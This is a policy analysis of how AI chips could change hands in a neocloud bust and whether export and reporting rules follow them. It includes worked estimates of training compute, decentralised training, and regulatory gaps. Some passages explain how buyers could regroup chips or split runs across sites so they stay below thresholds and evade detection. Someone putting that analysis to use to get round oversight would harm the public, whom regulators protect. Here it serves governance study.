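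Feeley was wrong to leave out the rise in early 2026, but the weakness in November supports the judgement that the rise would not last. It is too early to call this a collapse in demand. Parekh thinks American limits on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres may be freeing up chips for other customers, which would be a one-off increase in supply. SpaceX's lower price is also still high. The squeeze began as a credit problem, and by December there were signs that demand was softening too.

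### Why the kind of bust decides the buyer

In a credit-led bust, the chips still earn good money, and who takes them over depends mainly on who can pay. Large companies have an advantage because they can borrow cheaply. Suppose a cluster will earn $100 million a year, after running costs, for four more years and then be worthless. A buyer that borrows at 5 per cent, about what Meta paid on its five-year bonds, can afford to bid up to $355 million, while one that borrows at 15 per cent can afford only $285 million. The large company can win the auction with a bid of $290 million and still expect a profit.

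A large buyer can also pay quickly. Lenders want a buyer who can take over the staff, power contracts and customers in one transaction, and few small companies could do that for a cluster costing hundreds of millions. A credit-led bust is therefore likely to move most of the compute at operating sites to owners that regulators already know.

In a demand-led bust, cheap borrowing helps much less. If the same cluster will earn only $20 million a year, the two bids fall to $71 million and $57 million. If rents fall below the cost of electricity and staff, the cluster is worth nothing as a business, even to a company that can borrow for free.

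The large buyers would probably also have idle chips. A hyperscaler with half its machines unused would gain nothing from buying more of the same machines, and its shareholders would want it to cut spending. It might still want a powered site for the future, but with prices this low it could wait for more neoclouds to fail.

Lenders might then leave the machines switched off and hope for better prices. But waiting is expensive, and eventually their only option may be to sell the machines in lots. The bidders would be those with an unusual use for the chips or unusually cheap power, including universities, small AI companies and the brokers who supply buyers that cannot get chips legally. The pessimistic view is strongest in this case.

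A credit-led bust can turn into a demand-led one, because AI start-ups that rent from neoclouds also depend on investors' money and will rent fewer chips if they can't raise it. But neoclouds that can't borrow stop ordering chips, so the supply of compute grows more slowly and existing chips hold their value better. New chips make up so much of the world's compute that a pause in orders could affect rents within months.

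### Global Crossing

When credit disappears and there is too much capacity, expensive infrastructure can sell for far less than it cost to build, as happened in the telecoms bust of the early 2000s. Global Crossing, which said its international fibre-optic network had cost more than $15 billion to build, went bankrupt in 2002. In December 2003, Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought 61.5 per cent of the reorganised company for $250 million. By then, creditors had seen about $11 billion of debt and preferred stock shrink to $200 million.

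At that price, all the company's shares were worth about $407 million. Including its remaining debt, the company was worth roughly $607 million, or 4 per cent of what the network had cost. The old investors lost nearly everything, but the cables stayed in place and carried traffic for years.

The buyer belonged to Temasek, an investment company owned by the government of Singapore. A Hong Kong company, Hutchison Whampoa, had planned to join the purchase but withdrew in 2003 during an American security review. Before the sale closed, Global Crossing and the buyer signed a Network Security Agreement with the US Departments of Defense, Justice and Homeland Security and the FBI. The agreement required Global Crossing to control its American network from inside the United States, let officials inspect its facilities, and put American citizens in charge of security.

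The case partly supports the optimistic view, because a bust let the government set new conditions on infrastructure that was already running, and the agencies knew exactly who had bought it. They could set those conditions because the buyer was foreign and the company needed permission to transfer its telecoms licences. A sale of chips by one American company to another might not give officials that opportunity.

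Fibre was also easier to keep together than chips are. Digging up a seabed cable to sell in pieces would have been unprofitable, but a liquidator can remove servers from a building in a few days. An investor could wait ten years for internet traffic to fill the cables, whereas most of today's chips will be obsolete in ten years. Feeley expects investment-grade companies and state-linked investors to buy powered sites at a fraction of their cost, as Singapore Technologies Telemedia did with fibre. The comparison fits the sites much better than the chips inside them.

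### Hyperscalers and other large customers

The most likely buyers of a big neocloud are companies that already depend on it. Customers paid in advance on 70 per cent of CoreWeave's deals in 2026. If CoreWeave failed, a customer that had paid for a year of compute might recover only part of its money in bankruptcy, but it could still get the full year of compute by helping to keep the machines running. Microsoft or Meta might lend to CoreWeave, take over its leases or buy the clusters that serve them.

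Hyperscalers would have less interest in the many small neoclouds. A cluster of 2,000 older chips in somebody else's building may not repay the cost of inspecting it and connecting it to the buyer's systems. Google and Amazon also have their own chips. Because CoreWeave is much bigger than the other neoclouds, a few large sales could account for most of the compute. The remaining sales would be more numerous and harder to track.

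Nvidia could become an important customer of neoclouds that survive. Under its guarantees, which usually last six years, Nvidia promises to rent a neocloud's chips at agreed prices if other customers don't want them. In return, it takes part of the revenue above those prices. Nishball and colleagues give an example in which the guaranteed price is $3.68 an hour and the neocloud rents the chips to others for $6.75. Nvidia takes 40 per cent of the difference, or $1.23, and the neocloud keeps $5.52. Banks size their loans to neoclouds so that the guaranteed income would be at least 1.3 times the payments due.

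In a demand-led bust, neoclouds could use these guarantees, and Nvidia would then rent back chips it had sold them. The chips would stay where they were, but a very large company would decide who used them. Parekh cites The Information's count of up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments that Nvidia had disclosed by its July quarter. Much of that covers leases on buildings, though, and many neoclouds have no guarantee. Nvidia's own income would also fall sharply in such a bust.

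### Lenders as owners

Private credit funds, insurers and banks have little experience of the cloud business, but they would probably own some clusters for a time, whether they wanted to or not. McNulty notes that aircraft lenders can use certified appraisers, an international registry and standard maintenance records, while chip lenders have a few new price indices. A fund that seized a cluster would most likely hire another cloud company to run it, and that company would be the natural choice to check customers.

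This is better for a regulator than a quick sale in lots, because large lenders are easy to find and financial supervisors already watch many of them. Feeley expects the risk to end up with fewer, larger and more regulated institutions. But a financial supervisor checks whether an insurer can pay its policyholders and has no reason to ask what a tenant is training on the chips. Lenders also want to exit the investment, and a fund that has recovered its money by renting out a cluster may have little reason to care where the old chips go.

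### Sovereign funds

State-linked investors can hold assets longer than private funds can and may accept a lower return for strategic reasons. A Gulf or Asian fund might buy an American neocloud whole, as Temasek's subsidiary bought control of Global Crossing. The new owner would be easy to identify, and security negotiations could produce stronger rules than the old owner had followed.

A sovereign fund that wants computing power in its own country may prefer to buy the chips and ship them there. That would require an export licence for many destinations and put the chips outside the direct reach of American inspectors. It is therefore much better for compute governance if the fund buys the site rather than just the chips.

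### A public cloud from stranded data centres

Governments could also buy the chips. Ramzanali proposes that Congress respond to a crash by turning stranded data centres into a public cloud, a publicly owned service alongside commercial ones. Bankrupt neoclouds and special-purpose vehicles might have to sell their assets at steep discounts, sometimes in court-ordered auctions. Congress could allow national laboratories, similar research centres and state computing projects to bid for them.

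The service could build on the National AI Research Resource, a pilot run by the National Science Foundation that gives researchers access to a mix of public and commercial computing. Critics worry that paying for researchers to use commercial clouds will strengthen the hyperscalers. Publicly owned machines would avoid this. Ramzanali warns that government bidders should avoid pushing up the price, and also mentions a scheme in which companies would lease spare compute to public systems.

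Ramzanali wants to widen access to compute, but the proposal would also help with oversight, because a national laboratory knows where its machines are and who has an account on them. Government buyers would be most useful in a demand-led bust, when the hyperscalers might not bid and the chips could otherwise be sold in lots. In a credit-led bust, they would probably be outbid by companies that could earn more from the same chips.

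The price might be manageable. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI infrastructure at about $50 billion, so a 100-megawatt site costs about $5 billion to build. The government would pay $2.15 billion for it at 43 per cent of cost, the value left in Feeley's illustration, or $200 million at Global Crossing's 4 per cent. Running the site at full power would add about $61 million a year for electricity at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour. Staff and repairs would cost extra.

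Time is a bigger obstacle than price. A bankrupt company's lenders may want a sale within weeks, while a new federal programme needs authorisation, money and people who can judge what a used cluster is worth. When Ramzanali wrote in March 2026, the bill to make the research resource permanent was still pending. Unless Congress gave the laboratories authority and funds before a crash, other buyers would probably take the best sites before the laboratories could bid.

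## What buyers of scattered chips could do with them

Fifty chips are far too few to train a frontier model, but they can run a model that somebody else has published. How much more a buyer could do depends on how many chips it can power, cool, connect and keep working.

### Servers and racks

Most H100s come in servers of eight. *Training on Cloud GPUs*, a guide from the open AI research project Marin, lists eight per machine at both CoreWeave sites the project uses. Each server is a complete computer with fast links between its chips. Fans can cool it, and a new owner can run it in an ordinary server room that has enough power.

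An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its AI chips alone. One server would therefore need about 11 kilowatts, a lot of fifty chips about 70, and 1,000 chips about 1.4 megawatts. Many universities and factories could supply 70 kilowatts. But 1.4 megawatts is the average demand of about 1,100 American homes, and a small company would probably have to rent space in a data centre to get it. Getting a connection that large is harder than paying for the electricity, which would cost only about $700,000 for ten months at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour.

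Nvidia's NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack of 72 newer chips, is much harder to split up. Cables inside the rack let all 72 chips work almost like a single processor, and the chips sit on boards made for that rack, so a liquidator can't pull out eight and sell them as an ordinary server. The buyer has to take the whole rack, which weighs more than a tonne and draws about 130 kilowatts at full load, and put it somewhere with liquid cooling.

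The cables matter because developers now build large models as mixtures of experts. Each piece of text passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts, which are spread across different chips. Nvidia explains that the chips must therefore exchange data at every layer in every training step. Small delays add up until extra chips no longer speed up training. Each chip in an NVL72 can exchange data with the others in it about 18 times faster than with chips in other racks.

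Nvidia sells these racks, so it has an interest in saying that developers need them, and some developers manage with less. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pre-training a mixture-of-experts model with roughly a trillion parameters on shared public machines, which people had considered infeasible partly because of the connections between chips. Flexible software made up for some of the hardware's limits. Still, a buyer who takes 125 H100 servers from a liquidator without the network switches loses much of what made them a training cluster.

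Rack-scale systems should scatter less than older servers, but each one that disappears is a bigger loss because an NVL72 counts as about 180 H100-equivalents. Gigabyte traced one 72-chip system to Shanghai, which shows that a rack can cross a border intact. Chips of this generation already made up most of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a bust in 2027 or later would put more racks on the market than one in 2025 would have.

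### Failures and staff

A buyer would also have to replace chips that fail. At the failure rate McNulty calculates, about 9 per cent a year, a buyer running 1,000 H100s for ten months would need around 75 replacements, possibly without a warranty. If training stopped as often per chip as it did in Meta's Llama 3 run, someone would have to restart it about every two days.

That is manageable compared with what happens in a very large cluster, where doubling the number of chips halves the average time between failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. A conventional training run that halts at every failure did useful work 72 per cent of the time with 150,000 chips, and 18 per cent of the time with 2.4 million. A small buyer avoids this problem but still needs people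 who can diagnose a fault.

Marin's history gives some idea of how many people this takes. Hall (2026) recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the project once had a single full-time employee, who had to manage a large run on borrowed chips that the lender could reclaim at any moment. One person was not enough, and the run became unstable and finished only after Marin moved it to more reliable hardware. Marin now has ten full-time staff, and its systems recover from most hardware faults without anyone stepping in.

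Ten people is a small company, but Marin's staff rent their newest chips from CoreWeave, so somebody else looks after the building, cooling and cables. The AI company Imbue set up its own cluster to train a model with 70 billion parameters. It called the setup "an enormous challenge", even with help from the staff of Voltage Park, a cloud company. Software causes trouble as well. Sirovatka (2026), in *Trinity Large & torchtitan*, reports that upgrading a software library cut a cluster's training speed by 10 per cent.

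A bust would make it easier to hire people with some of these skills, because failed neoclouds would lay them off. A university or a funded start-up could probably put together a team to run 1,000 chips, but a broker with a warehouse would have to sell its chips to somebody who could.

### How much training a cluster can do

A simple formula gives the amount of computation in a training run:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

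Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform each second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At 16-bit precision the peak is half that, about 989 trillion, which is the figure usually used to estimate training. Utilisation is the share of the peak that goes into useful training work. Chips spend the rest of their time waiting for data, for each other or for repairs.

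At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^17 useful operations a second (1,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4). They would need about 293 days to reach 10^25 operations, while 10,000 H100s would need about 29 days.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), several leading models of 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were trained with about twice that much compute.

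Frontier runs are now far above the EU threshold. Developers rarely publish the numbers, and Epoch AI has little data on closed models since early 2025, but its comparison with decentralised projects implies that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took several times 10^26 operations. In December 2025, Epoch estimated that a gigawatt data centre could support a frontier-scale run of 3 × 10^27 operations. With frontier training compute growing about fivefold a year, 3 × 10^27, or 300 times the EU threshold, is a reasonable round figure for a leading run in 2026.

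| H100s | Training compute in 100 days (FLOP) | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 3 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.7 × 10^22 | 100 years | 30,000 years |
| 50 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 16 years | 4,800 years |
| 1,000 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 293 days | 240 years |
| 10,000 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 29 days | 24 years |
| 100,000 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 3 days | 2.4 years |

The chips would be obsolete long before most of these runs finished. In practice, a buyer of a single small lot can't reach the EU threshold, a buyer with 1,000 chips can barely reach it, and a buyer with fewer than 100,000 can't match a frontier run.

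Two real runs suggest that even these times are optimistic. On 5 November 2026, Marin finished pre-training a model with 535 billion parameters, after around 80 days on 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes the design. The model trained on 18 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), with only 23 billion of its parameters active for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the run used about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the EU threshold.

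A GB200 can perform about 2.5 times as many operations a second as an H100, so the formula would predict about 5.3 × 10^24 operations in 80 days at 40 per cent utilisation, more than twice what Marin achieved. Marin's real utilisation was about 19 per cent, or slightly higher because the six-operations rule leaves out some of the work. Trinity Large, the model Sirovatka describes, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens in a month, using 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips. That works out at about 1.6 × 10^24 operations and a utilisation of 12 or 13 per cent.

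Both teams used new chips that engineers had less experience with, and mixture-of-experts models are hard to run efficiently. Developers have used H100s for years, so a buyer might use them more efficiently. But at 20 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s would take 585 days to perform 10^25 FLOP.

Such clusters have also become compact. Marin's 768 chips would fill eleven NVL72 racks, which could fit in one large room. Marin could not easily have found the money for them, though. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains that the compute was a gift from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, and that most academic and even most commercial labs cannot afford computing on this scale. A collapse in prices would change that. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour for an H100, using 1,000 of them for 293 days would cost about $19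 million. If a demand-led bust cut the price by 80 per cent, it would cost less than $4 million.

### How many chips could scatter

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Hyperscalers held 71 per cent of them and Chinese companies had openly bought about 5 per cent, which leaves about 4.8 million that might be resold in small lots. If 5 per cent of those were resold that way, about 240,000 H100-equivalents would be scattered among buyers.

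The 5 per cent is a guess, and the pool has grown. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the world's stock to roughly triple again during the year. The last column of the table applies that growth and assumes the shares held by hyperscalers and Chinese companies stay the same.

| Share of the pool resold in small lots | Pool at end of 2025 (4.8 million) | Pool at end of 2026 (14.4 million) |
|---|---|---|
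| 1% | 48,000 | 144,000 |
| 5% | 240,000 | 720,000 |
| 10% | 480,000 | 1,440,000 |
| 20% | 960,000 | 2,880,000 |

If chip sales grew at You's slower rate, the 2026 pool would be about 12.8 million, and 5 per cent of it would be 640,000. Excluding CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, whose big operating sites would probably attract big buyers, is a larger correction. It reduces the 2025 pool to 3.4 million and the 5 per cent estimate to 170,000. Nvidia's 2026 sales, however, suggest a larger pool.

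The first row best fits a credit-led bust, while the last two would require a severe demand-led one. Even the 5 per cent figure for 2025 is well below the number of chips that smugglers have probably already taken into China.

In one place, 240,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 2026 frontier run in about a year. If they were split into 4,800 lots of fifty, no lot could reach even the EU threshold within the life of the chips. Partial reassembly would worry a regulator. If dealers regrouped a tenth of the chips into clusters of 1,000, each of the 24 clusters could produce a model above the EU threshold in ten months if everything went well. A regulator would therefore learn more by watching for buyers who assemble clusters than by trying to track every server.

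### Training across distant sites

A group of small buyers could also leave the chips where they are and connect them over the internet. Conventional training would be very slow this way, because the chips need to share updates several times a second. Epoch AI's Ege Erdil told the newsletter Transformer that each hop along a chip or cable adds a fixed delay (*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*). Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years using the simplest method over home internet connections.

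Researchers have avoided much of this problem by making the sites communicate less. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model alone for up to 500 steps, then sends the others a summary of how its copy has changed. The sites combine their changes, update their copies and start again. Later versions compress the changes and send them in pieces while training continues, so the chips rarely have to wait.

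Google has taken this furthest with Decoupled DiLoCo, a system in which a central program collects changes to the model from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. If a site fails, the others carry on, and the failed site catches up when it returns. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which many data centres could get without new cables. Training finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation. In other experiments, models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1 per cent on benchmarks, against 64.4 per cent for conventional training.

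The system also works on mixed and part-time hardware, which is what a group of small buyers would have. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of Google's chips running at different speeds, and it performed about as well as one trained with the faster chips waiting for the slower ones. In another test, they quadrupled the number of sites for part of a run, which cut training time by 38 per cent with no loss of quality.

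Google owns all those sites and the network between them, but *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes how volunteers trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet links in a project that anyone could join. The model was broadly competitive with centrally trained models of its size. More than 70 contributors took part, according to 0G, a company that develops decentralised AI. 0G also describes a method for training models with 107 billion parameters, but the test lasted only 4,000 steps over a simulated connection.

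Splitting a training run across sites makes it less efficient, even when the connections are good. Epoch AI estimates that a run split across eight sites needs 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same quality as a run at one site. If that trend holds, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much. By the same rule, twenty buyers with fifty H100s each would need about 1.8 times as much compute as a single owner with all 1,000. They would take about 525 days, instead of 293, to match a central run of 10^25 operations. Each site would use only about 70 kilowatts, so officials would have little chance of finding it from its power use.

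Each site also has to hold a full copy of the model, so a very small lot of chips can't be used to train a very large model. The company Pluralis Research avoids this by giving each machine only part of the model, but the machines then need to exchange data much more often. It has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way.

It isn't yet clear how good the connections need to be for larger models. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training a model with only 22,000 parameters over long-distance fibre. The study found that sites could compress each number in an update from the usual 16 bits to 5, and lose their connection for 2 per cent of training rounds, with little loss of quality. But a few critical bits had to arrive intact. In a larger simulation, with 70 million parameters, an error rate of one in a million among those bits ruined the run.

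So far, projects that train models over the internet have used far less compute than frontier developers. Epoch AI's survey in December 2025 found that the largest completed pre-training runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, at most 6 per cent of the EU threshold. But the compute these projects use has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. If that continued while frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, they would catch up in about five and a half years.

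Epoch AI doubts that they will find enough chips to do so this decade. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to study proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. A network that size could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, twice the EU threshold and similar to GPT-4. A network with about $30 billion of equipment, as much as Bitcoin mining has, could reach 3 × 10^27. But Bitcoin miners earn money directly from their machines, and nobody has yet found an equally reliable way to pay people for training a model. A glut of cheap chips would help a network grow, but its members would still need a reason to cooperate.

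*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that the same methods also help hyperscalers combine several of their own data centres in one training run. Google had already trained Gemini across multiple sites, according to the computing specialist Lockwood, and each group of 4,096 chips held a copy of the model. One reason to use several sites is that limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond a single data centre, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt network of sites, which would use about 7,000 times the power of a 1,000-chip cluster. Its owner would be one of a few companies already well known to regulators.

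### Doing more with less compute

A fixed threshold covers less over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Hall reports that one of Marin's newer training recipes was 3.6 times as fast in practice as its earlier one. If the same improvement applied to a GPT-4-sized run of 2 × 10^25 operations, the run would fall to 5.6 × 10^24, well under the EU threshold, and 1,000 H100s could finish it in 163 days instead of 585. The real saving could be smaller, since GPT-4's developers may already have used some of the same techniques, but gains build on one another from year to year.

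Specialised models can shrink much faster. Open Athena's MarinDNA has a billion parameters and is competitive with Evo 2, a genetic model with 40 billion. Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations to train, about 1,980 times more than MarinDNA. At 40 per cent utilisation, one server with eight H100s could repeat MarinDNA's training in about four days. MarinDNA scores genetic variants, which isn't dangerous in itself, but Sastry and colleagues warn that other small specialised models could be. No plausible threshold would cover a single server running for four days.

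Regulators could lower the threshold as methods improve. A threshold of 10^24 operations would cover both Marin's new model and Trinity Large. It would also cover a growing number of universities and small companies, including Marin, which publishes its code and training records.

The bigger change for many buyers is that they no longer need to pre-train a model. They can download an open-weight one, whose developer has published its parameters for others to run and modify. Epoch AI describes models such as DeepSeek's as not too far behind the best closed ones. Marin's 535 billion parameters take up 535 gigabytes at 8-bit precision, and a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. A buyer could therefore run a model of that size on one second-hand server, with little memory to spare.

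Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 46 billion operations for Marin's model. A lot of fifty H100s doing useful work at 10 per cent of its peak speed could produce about 100,000 tokens a second, enough to run roughly 2,000 AI agents at once, each writing 50 tokens a second. The same lot would need 16 years to train a model up to the EU threshold, but it could run these agents on its first day. A training-compute threshold doesn't count the compute used to run them.

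Small clusters can also share some of the work of training. After pre-training, developers improve a model's reasoning by letting it attempt many problems, scoring the attempts and adjusting its parameters to make the better attempts more likely. The machines that generate attempts can use a copy of the model that is a few updates old, so slow connections matter much less. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 project used more than 800 machines in this way to improve a pre-trained 32-billion-parameter model. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as the ones adjusting the model. Prime Intellect ran the project's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place, which suggests that a central cluster is still more convenient when a developer can get one.

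### The frontier moves up as well

These gains are available to everyone. A technique that lets a buyer with 1,000 chips train a better model also lets OpenAI train a better one with a million. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and the compute used in frontier training runs has been growing about fivefold. If a small cluster stayed the same size for two years while frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, the compute gap would widen from 300-fold to 7,500-fold. Small buyers would have much better models than before but would be further behind the frontier.

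How reassuring that is depends on the danger. When attackers and defenders compete directly, as they often do in computer security, defenders can use frontier models to find and fix weaknesses before someone with a smaller model exploits them, so a lead of a year or two is very valuable. But some abilities might be dangerous at a fixed level, whatever models other people have. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon stays dangerous even after a laboratory elsewhere trains a better one. Falling compute requirements would eventually bring such an ability within reach of a small cluster, and growth at the frontier might only make that happen sooner, since open-weight developers tend to follow the leaders.

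The frontier might also advance more slowly after a bust. In a demand-led bust, leading developers would probably cut their largest training runs just as chips became cheap enough for small buyers, and the gap between the two groups would narrow. In a credit-led bust, the richest companies could keep expanding while small buyers struggled to afford chips, so the gap would probably grow.

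## Whether the law follows chips to new owners

A government can supervise the buyer of 1,000 second-hand chips only if some law applies to that buyer. American export law continues to apply to an advanced chip abroad however many times it changes hands. Almost no law applies to resale within the United States, so one American company can sell 10,000 AI chips to another without telling the government.

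### Whom the rules bind

The table shows who would have duties under each instrument, as the law stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | If hyperscalers buy the chips | If small buyers do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Must screen for Chinese and some other customers at foreign sites; no general duty at American sites | The same, but a buyer that uses all its own chips has no customers to screen |
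| Reports on large clusters | No American duty at home; in five Asian and Latin American countries, someone must report the sale | No American duty |
| Reports on large training runs | Developers report to the EU above its threshold, whoever owns the chips | The same, but few small clusters can reach the threshold |
| Export licences | Needed for China and other restricted destinations | Needed for the same destinations and also for sales in the five countries |
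| Chip tracking | No registry and no compulsory location checks | No registry and no compulsory location checks |

Apart from export licences, the law treats the two groups much the same. The rules apply to hyperscalers more often because they rent chips to other companies, train large models and operate in many countries. A small American company that runs a published model on fifty chips does none of these things, so no rule in the table affects it. That is partly deliberate, since Sastry and colleagues advise governments to leave small-scale compute alone. A more worrying gap is that a buyer could assemble 1,000 chips in Ohio through twenty purchases of fifty chips each and still have nothing to report.

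### The American rules that lapsed or never arrived

Under the 2023 executive order on AI, a company that bought a large computing cluster from a bankrupt neocloud would have had to report it. The order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster above the reporting threshold to report its location and total computing power. Developers also had to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

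President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, had proposed a permanent version the previous September but had not finished it. No federal rule seems to have replaced the order.

The bureau's other proposal, for cloud companies to check their customers, also stalled. In December 2024, the Asia Group wrote in *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* that the Commerce Department might still update the proposal before President Biden left office. The proposal had not taken effect by spring 2026.

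The bureau did not treat renting out a computer as an export. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a January 2009 advisory opinion concluded that export rules do not apply to computing capacity supplied through the cloud, and the bureau confirmed this in 2014. Chinese companies could therefore legally rent chips that they could not buy.

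The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let the bureau regulate foreigners' access to controlled chips over the internet. Cloud companies would then need to check their customers more thoroughly, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* points out.

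For now, a seller inside the United States faces few restrictions. It may not deal with people on the Treasury's sanctions lists, and it may not sell a chip knowing that the buyer intends to export it illegally. "Knowing" includes being aware that illegal export is highly probable, so a liquidator can't safely ignore obvious warning signs. But no rule requires the liquidator to look for them, report the buyer's name to the government, or ask what the chips are for.

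### The rule of 19 November 2026

The bureau's new rule on remote access does follow chips to new owners, as long as the chips are abroad. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applies during the public comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027, and some details could still change. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, so the office that has to enforce it did not draft it.

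The main new control concerns data centres that serve customers from Country Group D:5, a list of countries under an American arms embargo that includes China. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, or transfers it abroad, needs a licence if they know that it will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies that are based in those countries or Macau, or whose ultimate parent company is. The bureau decides applications case by case.

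Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at exactly 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at its 8-bit peak, so 12 million units equals about 760 H100s. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* supports this conversion by equating 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. Four of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks would stay just under the threshold, and five would exceed it.

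At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, roughly what Marin used for its 535-billion-parameter model. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough compute at one foreign site for a run of that size, and the site's owner would not need a licence under this control.

The rule adds up compute across "linked data centres" to stop providers from dividing a large customer among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The definition clearly covers a hyperscaler's connected campuses, but it is less clear whether it covers ten unrelated owners who each rent 700 chips to the same customer, even if the customer connects the chips for one training run using a method such as DiLoCo. Customer checks have the same splitting problem, which consolidation would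 reduce.

The rule covers later owners because it applies to changes in how the chips are used. Suppose a data centre in Japan buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers, goes bankrupt, and sells them to a company that wants to serve a Chinese AI developer. Morrison Foerster explains that the new use needs a licence even if the person holding the chips took no part in the original export. A licence is still needed if the chips have been built into a foreign-made server.

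The rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers carefully, including any direct or indirect ownership from Macau or a D:5 country. This check is narrower than the Egan and Heim scheme because it focuses on customers with links to particular countries. The rule does not require a data centre to report an American or French customer that is training a dangerous model. Recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt.

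Data centres that were already supplying such customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat should work on a neocloud that expects to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but it matters much less to one that is closing down or to a lender with no plans to buy more chips.

Lawyers may also test how far the bureau's powers extend. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements significant but contestable. The new control depends on the export or transfer of a physical chip, which helps reconcile it with the bureau's old view that renting out compute isn't an export. The control could be harder to defend where a data centre bought its chips years ago and has only taken on a new customer.

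### What the exclusion for American companies would do in a bust

The second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. The requirement covers transfers within each country as well as imports, so it applies when a company in Kuala Lumpur sells its chips to another company in the same city.

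Companies based in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, can receive chips in these countries without a licence if the transaction is reported. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes the reports as monthly and implies that the American company files them. Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must report, meaning whoever sends or hands over the chips. On that reading, a lender selling chips after a foreclosure would have to report the sale, rather than the hyperscaler buying them.

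Suppose Microsoft takes over a failing Singaporean neocloud with data centres in Malaysia. Before the takeover, the neocloud needed a licence for each new delivery of advanced chips. Afterwards, its ultimate parent is American, so new deliveries need only be reported. Officials can refuse a licence before the chips arrive, but a report normally covers a transaction they have already allowed. If hyperscalers took over many foreign neoclouds, American officials would have fewer licensing decisions to make and less power to stop a particular delivery.

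In exchange, they would be dealing with companies that American courts can easily reach. Singapore's police struggled to get records about Megaspeed from other countries, but an American agency can demand documents from Microsoft in Washington State. The exclusion also covers only the licence for the five countries, so Microsoft would still need a licence to supply a Chinese customer above the 12-million threshold using its new Malaysian chips.

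The exclusion is based on the assumption that American ownership makes diversion less likely. That seems reasonable for a hyperscaler, which has a lot to lose, but the exclusion does not depend on size, so an obscure buyer with a genuine American headquarters would also qualify. Supermicro is an American company, and its co-founder faces charges of diverting servers towards China.

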